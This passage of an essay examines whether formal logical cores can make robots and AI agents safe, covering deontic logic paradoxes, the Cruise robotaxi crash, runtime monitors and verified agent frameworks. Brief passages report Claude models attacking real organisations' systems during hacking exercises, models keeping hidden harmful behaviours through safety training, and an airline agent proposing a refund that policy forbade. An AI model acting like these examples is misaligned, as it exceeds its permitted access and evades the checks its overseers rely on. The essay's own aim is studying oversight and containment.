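A compromise is to apply factual detachment only when p is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. This suits the hospital fairly well, because the robot can't go back and give a dose once its time has passed. But the world model must then also correctly identify which facts people can still change. Loewer and Belzer found in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that each of the two main types of conditional obligation captures only part of what "ought" means.

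José Carmo and Andrew Jones tried to capture both parts by separating ideal duties from actual ones. Ideally, the robot gives the insulin and records it; as things are, it ought not to record it. They have revised their system several times since 1997, and Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, shows that the 2022 version still has absurd consequences. His example uses exam grades, but the argument works equally well for four painkillers, ranked from A, the best, to D:

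1. If only A and B are available, the robot ought to give A. It therefore ought to give "A or C", which comes to the same thing when there is no C.
2. If only C and D are available, it ought to give C, and therefore "A or C".
3. So if all four are available, it ought to give "A or C".
4. If A then runs out, the robot can still satisfy "A or C" by giving C. So it ought to give C, although B is better and is still in the cupboard.

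Kjos-Hanssen checked his results in the proof assistant Lean. He also proved that the strongest version of the 1997 system can include only one forbidden situation, which makes it unusable on a hospital ward where several things can go wrong.

Another repair uses defeasible rules, which hold unless there is an exception. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) treats norms as constraints that other rules can pre-empt, which avoids Chisholm's paradox. But new information can then cancel a conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic adding a premise never makes a proof invalid. The core may conclude at eight o'clock that an injection is permissible and have to withdraw that conclusion a minute later, when the patient's allergy is entered. Someone also has to write down all the exceptions.

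Govindarajulu and Bringsjord prefer a richer calculus, in which a statement of duty specifies who must do what, when, and on what condition. They admit that software containing such a logic is even harder to verify.

Saint Croix and Thomason argue that nobody has found a definitive solution because the paradox combines several problems that need different solutions. But an engineer needs only a logic that handles the violations likely to occur on a ward, and Parent and van der Torre have surveyed the many test cases in the literature. Some cores avoid the paradox entirely. Arkin's governor checks a list of true-or-false conditions and has no operator for "ought", so Chisholm's contradiction can't arise. However, its designers have to add a separate condition for anything it should do after a violation. The paradox therefore rules out standard deontic logic but not moral codes in general.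 Even so, a valid proof in a bad logic can lead the robot to give the third-best drug, so the choice of logic becomes part of the trusted base.

### One dose, two patients

Duties can also conflict when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose a doctor has prescribed the ward's last dose of an antidote to Clara, who has a 10% chance of dying without it. Before the robot gives it to her, David arrives with the same poisoning and a 60% chance of dying without the antidote. The antidote always works, and the robot can't reach a doctor in time. The code requires the robot to give each drug to the patient it was prescribed for and to help anyone in immediate danger. Standard deontic logic treats these duties as a contradiction, since there is only one dose.

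Clara gets the antidote if the hospital ranks the rule about prescriptions higher, and David gets it if the rule about danger ranks higher. A ranking is easy to check, but it ignores the size of the risks. With the prescription rule ranked higher, Clara would get the antidote even if her risk were 1% and David's 99%. Ranking also doesn't help when two people have claims under the same rule. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which Yampolskiy and Fox quote in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It outranks his other laws, but it protects Clara and David equally, so it can't determine who gets the antidote.

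A core that weighs outcomes would compare the expected number of deaths:

- Antidote to Clara: 0.6
- Antidote to David: 0.1
- Antidote to neither: 0.7

David gets the antidote. This seems right, but the core would also take the dose away from Clara if David's risk were only 11%. The core's choice also depends on good estimates of the risks, which a robot may not get in an emergency.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) compares outcomes without probabilities, using a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. In this logic, one action beats another only if it is at least as good whatever everyone else does, and sometimes better. If luck counts as another agent, giving the antidote to someone beats giving it to nobody, because it never leads to more deaths and may save a life. Giving it to one patient doesn't beat giving it to the other, because the robot can't know who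 would have survived without it. The robot therefore has a duty to use the antidote but no duty to choose David.

Refusing to act has the worst expected result and breaks both rules. It works well when waiting does no harm, which is probably why it seems a natural default for a core that blocks whatever it can't prove permissible. But if the code includes duties to help, the core must also prove that doing nothing is permissible. It couldn't prove any of the three options permissible, and the robot would do nothing only because its designers had exempted inaction from the check.

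But hospitals already settle many such conflicts in advance. Emergency departments have written rules about whom to treat first, and a core could apply them. Writing rules in logic can also reveal consequences that nobody wanted. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Intel proposed for self-driving cars, they found that a car could obey the rules and still help cause an accident.

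### "Innocent", "proportionate" and "intends"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's toy car. Moral and military rules are full of words like "vehicle" that have clear cases and doubtful ones. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2022) argues that a machine following the laws of war would have to handle very different kinds of rules, interpret words that vary in meaning, and reason about a situation as a whole.

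Take "innocent". Under the laws of war, civilians are protected unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers are protected once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Logic can express this structure:

MayTarget(x) ↔ (Soldier(x) ∨ TakingPart(x)) ∧ ¬Surrendered(x) ∧ ¬OutOfAction(x)

Logic can also handle doubt. The law requires that a person of uncertain status be treated as a civilian, which fits a core that blocks any attack it can't prove permissible. Suppose a teenager is carrying a box towards a gun position. The perception system has to establish whether the box contains ammunition or bread. If it is ammunition, someone still has to decide whether carrying it counts as taking part in hostilities, because neither a camera nor a prover can settle that. Carrying ammunition to a firing position probably does count and driving it from a factory to a port probably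 doesn't, but lawyers disagree about cases in between.

Logic can make judgements about what is "proportionate" consistent. If a commander decides that destroying a certain bridge does not justify five civilian deaths, a core can infer that it does not justify ten. But the first judgement has to come from a person, as it did in Arkin's design.

The term "intends" is easier to apply to a robot than to a person. A gun that checks its user's reasons has to infer them, but if a robot makes explicit plans, its core can check whether a patient's death is one of the steps that lead to the goal. The plan to take organs includes such a step, while a plan to relieve pain with a drug that may shorten life does not. This works only if the robot acts on the plan that the core checks.

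Engineers can often replace a vague word with something measurable. The rule "Never fire if anyone is within 200 metres" requires no judgement about innocence, but it blocks some lawful attacks, including some that would save lives. Where no substitute is good enough, a person can supply the judgement as a premise. A doctor could record that a patient's pain justifies a risky drug, and the core could check everything else. If she can make that judgement the day before, the robot can still work unsupervised. But if it depends on the patient's condition when the drug is due, she has to be there, and the weaker substitution claim fails for that decision.

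### Whose code?

Bringsjord's group has formalised the doctrine of double effect and a divine-command code, in which duties come from God's commands. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a utilitarian logic, which derives duties from the value of outcomes. These codes can give different verdicts on the robot that could end one patient's life support to get organs for five others. A utilitarian code that only counts lives would require the robot to do it. Double effect forbids it, because the patient's death is a means to saving the others. A divine-command code that includes "do not kill" also forbids it. A prover can produce a valid proof of each verdict from the corresponding code, but none of these proofs shows which code to adopt.

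Yampolskiy and Fox doubt that any single code based on abstract principles could ever satisfy humanity as a whole. A hospital doesn't need to satisfy humanity, but someone has to choose its robot's code, and there are several candidates:

- The manufacturer knows the robot best, but it has a commercial interest in the result and may sell the same code to very different societies.
- A legislature or regulator has authority over everyone, but laws change slowly and leave many details open.
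- A hospital's ethics committee knows the ward, but its patients didn't elect it, and the hospital across town may choose differently.
- Patients can decide about their own treatment, but not about who gets the last dose.

One sensible division of the work would be for the law to set limits, a committee to write the code within them, and patients to make the choices that affect only themselves. The committee could publish a draft with its verdicts on example cases, hear objections from patients and staff, and set a date for review.

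Voting on a code is harder than it sounds. Suppose all three members of a committee agree that the robot should give a certain sedative if and only if the drug is safe enough and a relative's consent is sufficient. They then vote on each question:

| | Safe enough? | Relative's consent sufficient? | Give the sedative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
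| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the rule that all three accept. If an engineer put the results into the core, a prover would find the contradiction but couldn't determine which vote to overturn. The committee would do better to vote on complete codes.

Advocates can fairly reply that hospital staff already disagree about moral questions. A decision may depend on who is on duty, and a written code at least lets people see how such decisions are made and object. Most of a care robot's work is also uncontroversial, since giving the right drug to the right patient is right under every moral theory. But some person or institution has to choose the code for the disputed cases, so the stronger claim that a formal core can replace human oversight can't rest on logic alone.

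### The halting problem

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue that a machine can't always recognise the right action, even when it has all the relevant information. In their thought experiment, an engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch. She may have hidden code in it that will some day send a train onto a track where people are working. She hands over the complete source code, and a robot must decide whether to release her. It should release her if the software is safe and keep her in custody otherwise.

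The argument relies on Alan Turing's 1936 theorem that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run for ever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would stop, and then did the opposite.

The engineer can build this problem into the switch. She picks any program B and writes software that, given an input of length n, runs B for n steps. If B has stopped by then, the software sends the train onto the closed track; otherwise it sends the train the safe way. Each run finishes quickly. But the software is dangerous if and only if B eventually stops, so a robot that could judge all such software correctly could also solve Turing's problem. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, published by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, explains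 that Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result in 1953 to other properties of programs, including safety.

The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every possible program, always finishes, never approves a dangerous program and never rejects a safe one. It allows a procedure that sometimes rejects safe programs, or a perfect procedure for a limited class of programs, such as the controller of the drug pump with three settings. Englert and colleagues accept that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial, and they make no claim about whether a human could do better. In a 2026 paper, Sharan proves, using his own definitions of the terms, that an accurate and trusted system must fail on some problems that a human can easily solve. The result concerns abstract problems, so it doesn't show that a nurse would catch a dangerous dose that a core had missed.

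In a comment on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro replies that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be formally verified, which makes the difficulty of verifying software in general irrelevant. The railway could refuse any software the engineer submits without a proof, as Tegmark and Omohundro would refuse it from an untrusted AI. Checking a proof always finishes, even though finding one may not. An honest engineer could keep her program simple enough to prove safe, for instance by using a fixed table that lists the setting for each train. The railway would sometimes reject safe software that lacked a proof, but it would never install dangerous software as long as the proof's assumptions held.

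Englert and colleagues would prefer a ban on autonomous weapons, but they want producers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof. They also worry that governments could use the theorem to excuse a war crime as a provably unavoidable error.

Omohundro's reply works best when refusing does little harm. If the railway rejects the software, staff can keep setting the switch by hand. But the robot in the thought experiment has to decide about a person, and if it keeps the engineer in custody until it has a proof, it may imprison her for ever even if she is innocent.

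## What happens in a situation the designers did not foresee?

Suppose a hospital has chosen a good moral code and found a logic that can express it. Its robot can still follow a correct rule, with a correct proof, and harm a patient, because the proof is about the ward in the world model and the patient is in the real one. Take a rule that a dose of a certain painkiller may contain at most 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. On three nights, something goes wrong:

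- On Monday, the scale in the bed reads 80 kilograms because a visitor has left a suitcase on the blanket. The patient weighs 60, so the robot gives 8 milligrams when the rule allows 6.
- On Tuesday, the scale is right, but the patient weighs 190 kilograms. The rule's authors had assumed weights of up to 120. Above that, the safe dose no longer rises in step with weight.
- On Wednesday, the patient has already taken tablets from her own handbag. The model lists every drug the hospital has given her, and has no variable for any other.

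When a robot doses patients by weight, a sensor can misreport, as when a suitcase adds to the measured weight. A patient's weight can also fall outside the range the engineers assumed, or something relevant, such as a handbag, can be missing from the model. Engineers can guard against the first problem by comparing tonight's weight with yesterday's. They can guard against the second by writing the weight limit down as a premise. The core then finds no proof for a patient of 190 kilograms and blocks the dose. If they assume the limit but do not write it down, the core finds a proof and the robot gives 19 milligrams. They cannot write a check for the third problem until somebody has thought of what is missing.

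Real accidents often combine these faults. At Warsaw, for instance, the landing gear sensors worked, but the A320's designers had not foreseen that kind of landing.

### The San Francisco robotaxi

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

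After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She got past the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour without braking first, and its driver fled. The impact threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi had been tracking her for more than half a minute, and the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not consider that the two might hit each other. It began tracking her only intermittently, braked late and struck her at 18.6 miles an hour. The timeline continues from that moment:

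- 0 seconds: The front bumper hits the woman. The collision detector classifies this as a side impact.
- 0.23 seconds: The left front wheel runs over her.
- 1.78 seconds: The taxi comes to a stop.
- 1.83 seconds: It moves off again, heading for the side of the road.
- 3.8 seconds: The left front wheel spins, because the woman's body is resisting the taxi's motion.
- 5.8 seconds: The software registers the wheel slip as a fault and starts to slow the taxi down.
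- 8.8 seconds: The taxi stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet.

She survived with severe injuries. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the taxi kept driving because it failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got its own position wrong.

The pull-over was a safety feature. A car standing in a traffic lane is a hazard, so after a minor collision the taxi was supposed to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. In simplified form, the rule seems to have been:

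SideImpact ∧ AbleToDrive → PullOver

A prover given "SideImpact" as a fact would have approved the manoeuvre. Koopman points out that "minimal risk" means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the lowest risk available. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so the taxi apparently did what its engineers had built it to do.

The misreport occurred even though one of the taxi's side cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. Cruise staff later called it unrealistic to expect a car to track a pedestrian through such an event, and the Quinn Emanuel report includes the phrase "insane hypothetical". Probably nobody would have put this exact sequence on a list of test cases, but the engineers only needed to foresee that the taxi might hit someone and then not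 know where that person was. A rule against moving off in that state would have covered this accident and many others. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff to move. They connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

The incident also reflects badly on human drivers, since one of them hit the woman first and drove away. But Exponent accepts that an alert, attentive driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have continued without investigating. Such a driver can tell that something is wrong without having a category for "person under the car".

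Correcting the model afterwards depends on people admitting what happened. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission in January, found that the company's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not point it out at their first meetings with regulators. The leaders expected a video to make it clear, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

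### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and it rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

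In interviews years later, Petrov described the knowledge he had that the system lacked. His training had taught him that an American first strike would be massive, so starting a war with five missiles made no sense. He also knew the system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, although this was weak evidence at first, because a missile needs several minutes to rise above the radar's horizon. He was never certain the alarm was false, and put the odds at about even.

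A formal core with the rule "report an attack if the satellites detect launches with high reliability" would have had a valid proof that it should report an attack. Petrov could apply his general knowledge of wars and new equipment to a fault that nobody had described to him.

But this is one case, and an officer who disbelieved every warning would also have been right that night. To distinguish good judgement from a habit of disbelief, we would need to know how Petrov handled a real attack, and there was none. Even an officer who judged only one such alarm in ten correctly would have a 10% chance of getting the first one right. Petrov thought that his colleagues, who unlike him had a purely military education, would have reported an attack. We also don't know what would have happened if Petrov had reported one, since his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation.

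Engineers could even write some of his knowledge into a formula. They could require radar confirmation before the system reports any attack with fewer than, say, 50 missiles. This rule is easy to write after 1983, but it would delay the warning if an enemy did fire only five missiles, perhaps to kill the country's leaders before they could respond.

### Can anyone model an open world?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI, the family of proposals that combines a world model, a specification and a verifier, think that unforeseen situations defeat the approach. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) makes this case, and its best example is the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers formally verified important properties of the computer's software, but they proved nothing about the descent through the atmosphere or whether a transistor would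 fail on the way. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave about four fifths of the risk in place.

Dickson expects even less for the dangers that worry people most. He argues that a verifier would need a precise model of the human body to prove that a new virus is harmless. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a person has about 36 trillion cells. The verifier would also need detailed measurements of the body's initial state.

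Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who likes formal methods and maintains a popular software testing tool, objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that with a world model "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather they spent that time working directly through what could go wrong. He adds that part of reality is unknown and so can't be modeled. For example, biologists recently discovered a kind of RNA in the human gut whose function nobody understands.

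Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that Dickson sets up a false choice between certainty and rough estimates. A proof can establish that two subsystems never run at the same time, but it can also establish that the chance of a part overheating is at most 1%, which is still a guarantee. She also argues that an inexact model can be useful as long as it over-approximates, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do and perhaps more.

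A braking car shows how this works. A car travelling at speed v on a road with grip μ needs a distance of

v² / (2 × μ × 9.8)

to stop, in metres, if v is in metres per second. At 20 metres per second, that is about 26 metres on a dry road with a grip of 0.8, and 68 metres on a wet one with a grip of 0.3. An engineer who doesn't know the grip, but knows that it lies between these values, can prove that a car which always keeps 68 metres clear will stop in time. The model is vague about the road, and the guarantee is sound anyway.

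The guarantee fails on ice, where the grip is 0.1 and the car needs 204 metres to stop. The engineer can widen the range to include ice, but then the car must either keep 204 metres clear even on a sunny day or have a reliable way to detect ice. And no range of grip covers a lorry that pushes the car from behind. Over-approximation deals well with uncertainty about quantities the engineer has identified, but it doesn't identify the ones the engineer has missed.

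Ammann applies the same approach to viruses. She suggests that to rule out infection, it would be enough to check whether any protein the virus makes could help it enter a human cell. This requires modelling only a tiny patch of the cell's surface, which makes it a much better idea than simulating all 36 trillion cells in a body. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that it is too hard at present. But a virus that destroyed wheat would pass, as would anything else that harms people without entering their cells.

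In his reply, Omohundro moves further away from proving claims about biology, though he may never have intended to prove any. A board of experts would keep a list of DNA sequences it considers safe, and the proof would show only that the synthesiser makes nothing else. Engineers could plausibly prove that. Hatfield-Dodds could rightly answer that this moves the problem again, this time to the experts, but they can spend months on a sequence and remove it from the list if they turn out to be wrong. Their review is design-time oversight, so the proposal supports the weaker substitution claim and depends on the stronger one being false.

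Omohundro also cites the world's five million bridges. Engineers build them with precise rules and know the conditions under which their models hold, and a computer could prove that a new design follows those rules. Bridges rarely fail, but the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which opened in July 1940, twisted itself apart four months later in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady pressure of much stronger winds, but their calculations left out the way moving air could amplify the deck's own twisting. Bridge models are good today partly because engineers have had a long time to learn from collapses. A new kind of machine has no such history, and if the machine is dangerous, people may not want to learn from its failures.

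*Reality Is the Final Verifier* argues more generally that no one can prove a model omits nothing important, because the proof would need a description of the world to compare it with, and that description would be another model. Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception for closed problems. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a model can include them all. The exception covers only the arithmetic, however, not questions about the physical world such as whether the chip overheats while adding.

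The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Ammann recommends her approach for systems such as electricity grids and supply chains, and doesn't claim that it suits chatbots, because language is too open a domain. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be one method among several. They still disagree about the large area between electricity grids and chatbots, which includes hospital wards and city streets.

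The most detailed argument is about driving. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* proposes building a safety guarantee in layers, from a verified operating system, through measured failure rates for the sensors, to Intel's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules. Simple, proven code would restrict the neural network's actions. The car could still crash, but it wouldn't cause crashes, provided that other road users obey the rules and nobody jumps out in front of it. One commenter objected that the road may be more slippery than the software estimates, or that the software may misread the layout of the street even when every sensor works. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich added that the car must also predict toddlers, deer and new kinds of scooter, and concluded that safety in an open world can't be proved. The essay's author agreed with this as a general claim and, at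 Dietterich's suggestion, added "Modulo Assumptions" to the title, meaning "given these assumptions".

That standard would have excused at least part of what happened in San Francisco, because the woman was crossing against the signal and another driver hit her first. It would not have excused the car's pulling over afterward. Other people will sometimes break the rules, so anyone who lists the assumptions behind a car's design also has to ask what the car will do in the seconds after one of them fails.

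### Somebody else's server

One participant in the debate over Dickson's essay offered an example from software. A programmer can prove that her program never writes past the end of its own memory. But suppose she also wants to prove that it will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's database server. Even if every message her program sends is ordinary, some sequence of them may crash an old version of the server.

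To prove that this won't happen, she would need a model that includes the code of the server and of every other machine her messages might reach. She could in principle search that model for faults, but the faults would then no longer be unknown. She could instead assume that any message may be harmful, which would make her program provably harmless but unable to communicate. Or she could allow only messages that the server has handled before, but a message it has handled safely a million times may still make it fail if a backup is running when the message arrives.

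The best answer is to verify the server instead of the AI. The fault is in the server, so its owner should prove that no sequence of messages can crash it. This is close to Omohundro's programme, which aims to make infrastructure safe against attack and doesn't try to prove that an AI is harmless to everything it meets. The approach works for servers because people can rewrite them, but it doesn't work for hospital patients, whose organs can't be redesigned and verified.

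### Bounding the error of a sensor

Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the perception contract, an idea from Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois for dealing with perception errors. Many self-driving vehicles have one part that estimates where things are, usually with neural networks, and another that decides what to do. Mitra's group first assumes that the vehicle would be safe if its estimates were perfect. It then works out how large the errors can be before the vehicle becomes unsafe, and tests whether the neural network's errors stay within that limit.

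A faulty speedometer illustrates the principle. Suppose it is never wrong by more than 5 miles an hour:

|Reading − True speed| ≤ 5

If a speedometer is off by at most 5, a driver who keeps the reading at or below 45 in a 50 zone is going no faster than 50. She doesn't need to know why the speedometer is wrong, or in which direction. Similarly, nobody has to understand how a neural network estimates a car's distance from the centre of its lane, as long as the estimate's error has a known limit.

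The group has used this method to prove the safety of lane-keeping systems for cars and landing systems for aircraft. When Nautilus published its article, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing drones on aircraft carriers, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aeroplane.

The proof assumes a limit on the error, and the evidence for that limit is statistical. If a network stays within the limit in all of 3,000 tests, an engineer can be 95% confident that it exceeds the limit less than about once in a thousand times. This holds only if the tests resemble the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, so a week of testing in clear weather provides no such assurance about fog. Perception contracts also suit quantities better than categories. If an estimate of a car's position can be wrong by 20 centimetres, the controller can leave 20 centimetres to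 spare. It can't add a similar margin for a category error, such as the Cruise taxi mistaking a frontal impact for a side impact.

### Noticing that the model has failed

A machine may still be able to detect that something is wrong in a situation its designers did not foresee. A runtime monitor is a program that watches a running system and intervenes when a stated condition is violated. Ammann proposes using one to compare sensor readings with the world model's predictions, and to switch the machine to more cautious behaviour if they disagree. The system's safety guarantee depends on the world model being accurate, and the monitor checks for signs that it isn't. This answers one critic's remark that nobody would need such a monitor if they really had a guarantee.

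A check of this kind ended the dragging in San Francisco. The taxi stopped because its software detected unexpected wheel slip, although it never recognised that a person was underneath. Koopman notes that the taxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. However, the software took about four seconds from when the taxi moved off to register the fault, and the taxi took another three to stop.

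Monitors can therefore help even with things the model leaves out, provided those things affect something the monitor measures. In the hospital, no sensor can show what is in the patient's handbag, but her breathing will slow if she has had too much painkiller. A monitor that checks her breathing after each dose can detect this without identifying the cause. The engineers would benefit from monitoring the outcomes they care about most, as well as the causes they thought of. This works less well when the first measurable effect is the harm itself.

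Some assumptions can also be checked before anything goes wrong. Krentsel and colleagues discuss a case in which Anthropic's Claude models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In three of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, the models entered the systems of real organisations and treated them as part of the exercise. A rule that allowed attacks only on simulated targets would not have helped if the machine's model labelled every target as simulated. A simple test for an internet connection before the exercise would have exposed the false assumption. Krentsel and colleagues warn that monitors derived from the same documents as the system may share its omissions, and want operators to add independent measurements.

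It is hard to choose how sensitive a monitor should be. Suppose a hospital group has a thousand robots, and the monitor on each one compares the model with the sensors once a second. That makes 86.4 million comparisons a day. If only one in a million gives a false alarm, there will be about 86 needless stops a day across the group. The engineers can reduce this number by tolerating larger differences, but then the monitors will miss more real mismatches. For patterns more complicated than wheel slip or breathing, the monitor is often itself a neural network that has learned what normal data look like. Dietterich doubts that anyone can guarantee that such a network will distinguish unfamiliar data from familiar data, since it has learned only from the latter.

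### When is there somewhere safe to stop?

A monitor is useful only if the machine has something better to do when the monitor detects a problem. One design that Ammann recommends pairs an advanced controller, which nobody has proved safe, with a simple backup that engineers can verify. Before each step, a checker tests whether the backup could still bring the machine to safety afterwards. If not, the backup takes over while there is still time. This means nobody has to prove that the advanced controller's whole plan is safe. The checker has to look only a couple of steps ahead, which makes its predictions far more reliable than a forecast for the whole day.

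The design assumes that a safe state exists, that the machine can reach it, and that the machine can detect when it has done so. A train can usually meet these conditions by stopping, unless it lacks room to brake or is on fire in a tunnel. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so it may need half an hour to reach its nearest safe state. A pump that delivers a painkiller can normally switch itself off safely, but one that delivers a drug to maintain a patient's blood pressure may kill the patient by switching off.

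The Cruise taxi had two possible fallbacks, staying where it was and pulling over. Staying put is better with a person under the car, and pulling over is better after a scrape on a fast road. The right choice depended on the type of collision, which the taxi had misidentified. A fallback doesn't protect anyone from a faulty world model if choosing the fallback requires a correct one. Here the engineers could have compared the harm each mistake might cause. A taxi that stays put unnecessarily blocks a lane until someone arrives, while one that moves when it shouldn't may drag a person along the road. On most city streets, that favours staying put when the type of collision is uncertain, although the choice would be harder on a motorway.

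The Soviet Union had to weigh similar risks on a far larger scale. If it ignored a real attack, it would lose many of its missiles on the ground, and if it responded to a false alarm, it would start a nuclear war. Waiting was still less dangerous, partly because its submarine missiles would survive a first strike. By deploying them, Soviet planners had in effect made it possible to wait for the radar.

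Engineers can often do the same on a smaller scale by adding a spare pump, a longer gap between vehicles or a second power supply. When this works, an unforeseen situation causes a delay, and the weaker substitution claim is at its most plausible. Some machines have no safe state, however much equipment is added. A ventilator can't safely switch itself off, so hospitals keep a hand-operated bag next to it, and somebody has to be there to squeeze it.

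## Can a logical core restrain today's language-model agents?

A language-model agent must handle almost anything people can put into words, so no engineer can write a world model that covers all its work. But the language model at its centre only produces text. When an agent refunds a customer or deletes a file, ordinary software reads the text and carries out the request. Engineers can put a formal core in that software and prove things about the core that they can't prove about the language model.

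### Why engineers don't verify the model itself

A proof about a whole language model would need a formula for what the model must never do. An engineer can easily write one for "no answer is longer than 200 words", but nobody has one for "no answer misleads the reader", because whether an answer misleads depends on what its words mean, whether they are true and what the reader already believes.

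The size of the models is another obstacle. Many neural networks consist of units that either pass a signal on or block it, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks this size, designed to help drones avoid collisions, using a method that rules out most combinations without trying them. Later tools can handle much larger networks, but mostly for narrow questions, such as whether slightly altering a picture can change the label a network gives it. Even a small language model has billions of adjustable numbers. Better tools may reduce this obstacle, but they won't supply the missing formula.

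Developers therefore train models to behave well and test whether they do, which provides evidence of good behaviour but not proof. Moon and Varshney (2026) point out in *Containment Verification* that models with a deliberately hidden harmful behaviour have kept it through standard safety training.

### One refund, step by step

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, describe an agent that handles an airline's customer service. A simulated customer says she booked a flight ten hours ago and wants to cancel it for a full refund. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket, with no travel insurance, booked more than 24 hours earlier. It then proposes the refund anyway. A formal core would handle the proposal like this:

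1. Proposed action: The model writes a request to cancel reservation 3RK2T9 and refund the full price.
2. Typed form: Software turns the request into a record with fixed fields, such as Refund(reservation: 3RK2T9, share: 100%). Each field accepts only one type of value, and a request that doesn't fit the form goes no further.
3. Facts: The core fetches the booking date, ticket class and insurance from the airline's database.
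4. Rule: For basic economy tickets, in simplified form, FullRefund(r) → BookedWithin24Hours(r) ∨ Insured(r).
5. Verdict: Neither condition is true, so the core blocks the refund and returns the reason to the model.

In the actual test, another copy of the same language model, with the rules in its instructions, did the checking and reached the same verdict. The agent explained the rule, the customer insisted that she had booked ten hours ago, and the agent transferred her to a human colleague. The benchmark counts this as a success, but it also brings back action-time oversight, since a person now has to decide how to handle her case.

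The third step matters because the booking time the customer gives differs from the one in the database. If the model took the time from the conversation, the core would have a valid proof that she was entitled to her money.

The second step can also go wrong. *VeriGuard* (2025) uses a language model to extract the details of an agent's action and passes them to a policy function, which allows or denies the action. In an example from its instructions, the text lists alex@example.com and "Dona Jhonson" as recipients of an email, but the extracted list contains dona@example.com, which isn't in the text. If the agent's email program looks up Dona's address and finds a different one, the email will go to an address the policy function never checked. It is safer to check the typed record and then carry out exactly the action it describes.

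### A proof that covers every possible request

Moon and Varshney implement the typed record. They verify the agentic framework, the software that passes a model's requests to files, databases and the internet, and assume nothing about the model. They compare this to a nuclear reactor whose control rods drop under gravity if the operators lose control for any reason.

A refund desk shows how a proof can leave the model out. The core keeps a running total, t, of the day's refunds. The total starts at 0 and has a limit of 1,000 euros. When the model requests a refund of x euros, where x is positive, the core follows one instruction:

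If t + x ≤ 1,000, pay x and add x to t. Otherwise, pay nothing.

The total can then never exceed 1,000. It starts within the limit and changes only when the core pays. Before paying, the core checks that the new total, t + x, is within the limit. This argument doesn't depend on how the model chose x, so the limit holds even if the model is confused, or hostile and cleverer than any engineer.

Moon and Varshney prove a general version of this. Their rules have the form

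Π(s, a, e, s′)

where s is the state before an action, a is the action the model requests, e is the effect the framework produces, and s′ is the state afterwards. For the refund desk, s is the day's total so far and e is a payment or nothing. Engineers first prove that an abstract model of the framework obeys the rule for every possible sequence of actions. They then prove that each step of a more detailed model of the program matches a step of the abstract one. According to the theorem, the detailed model also obeys the rule at every step.

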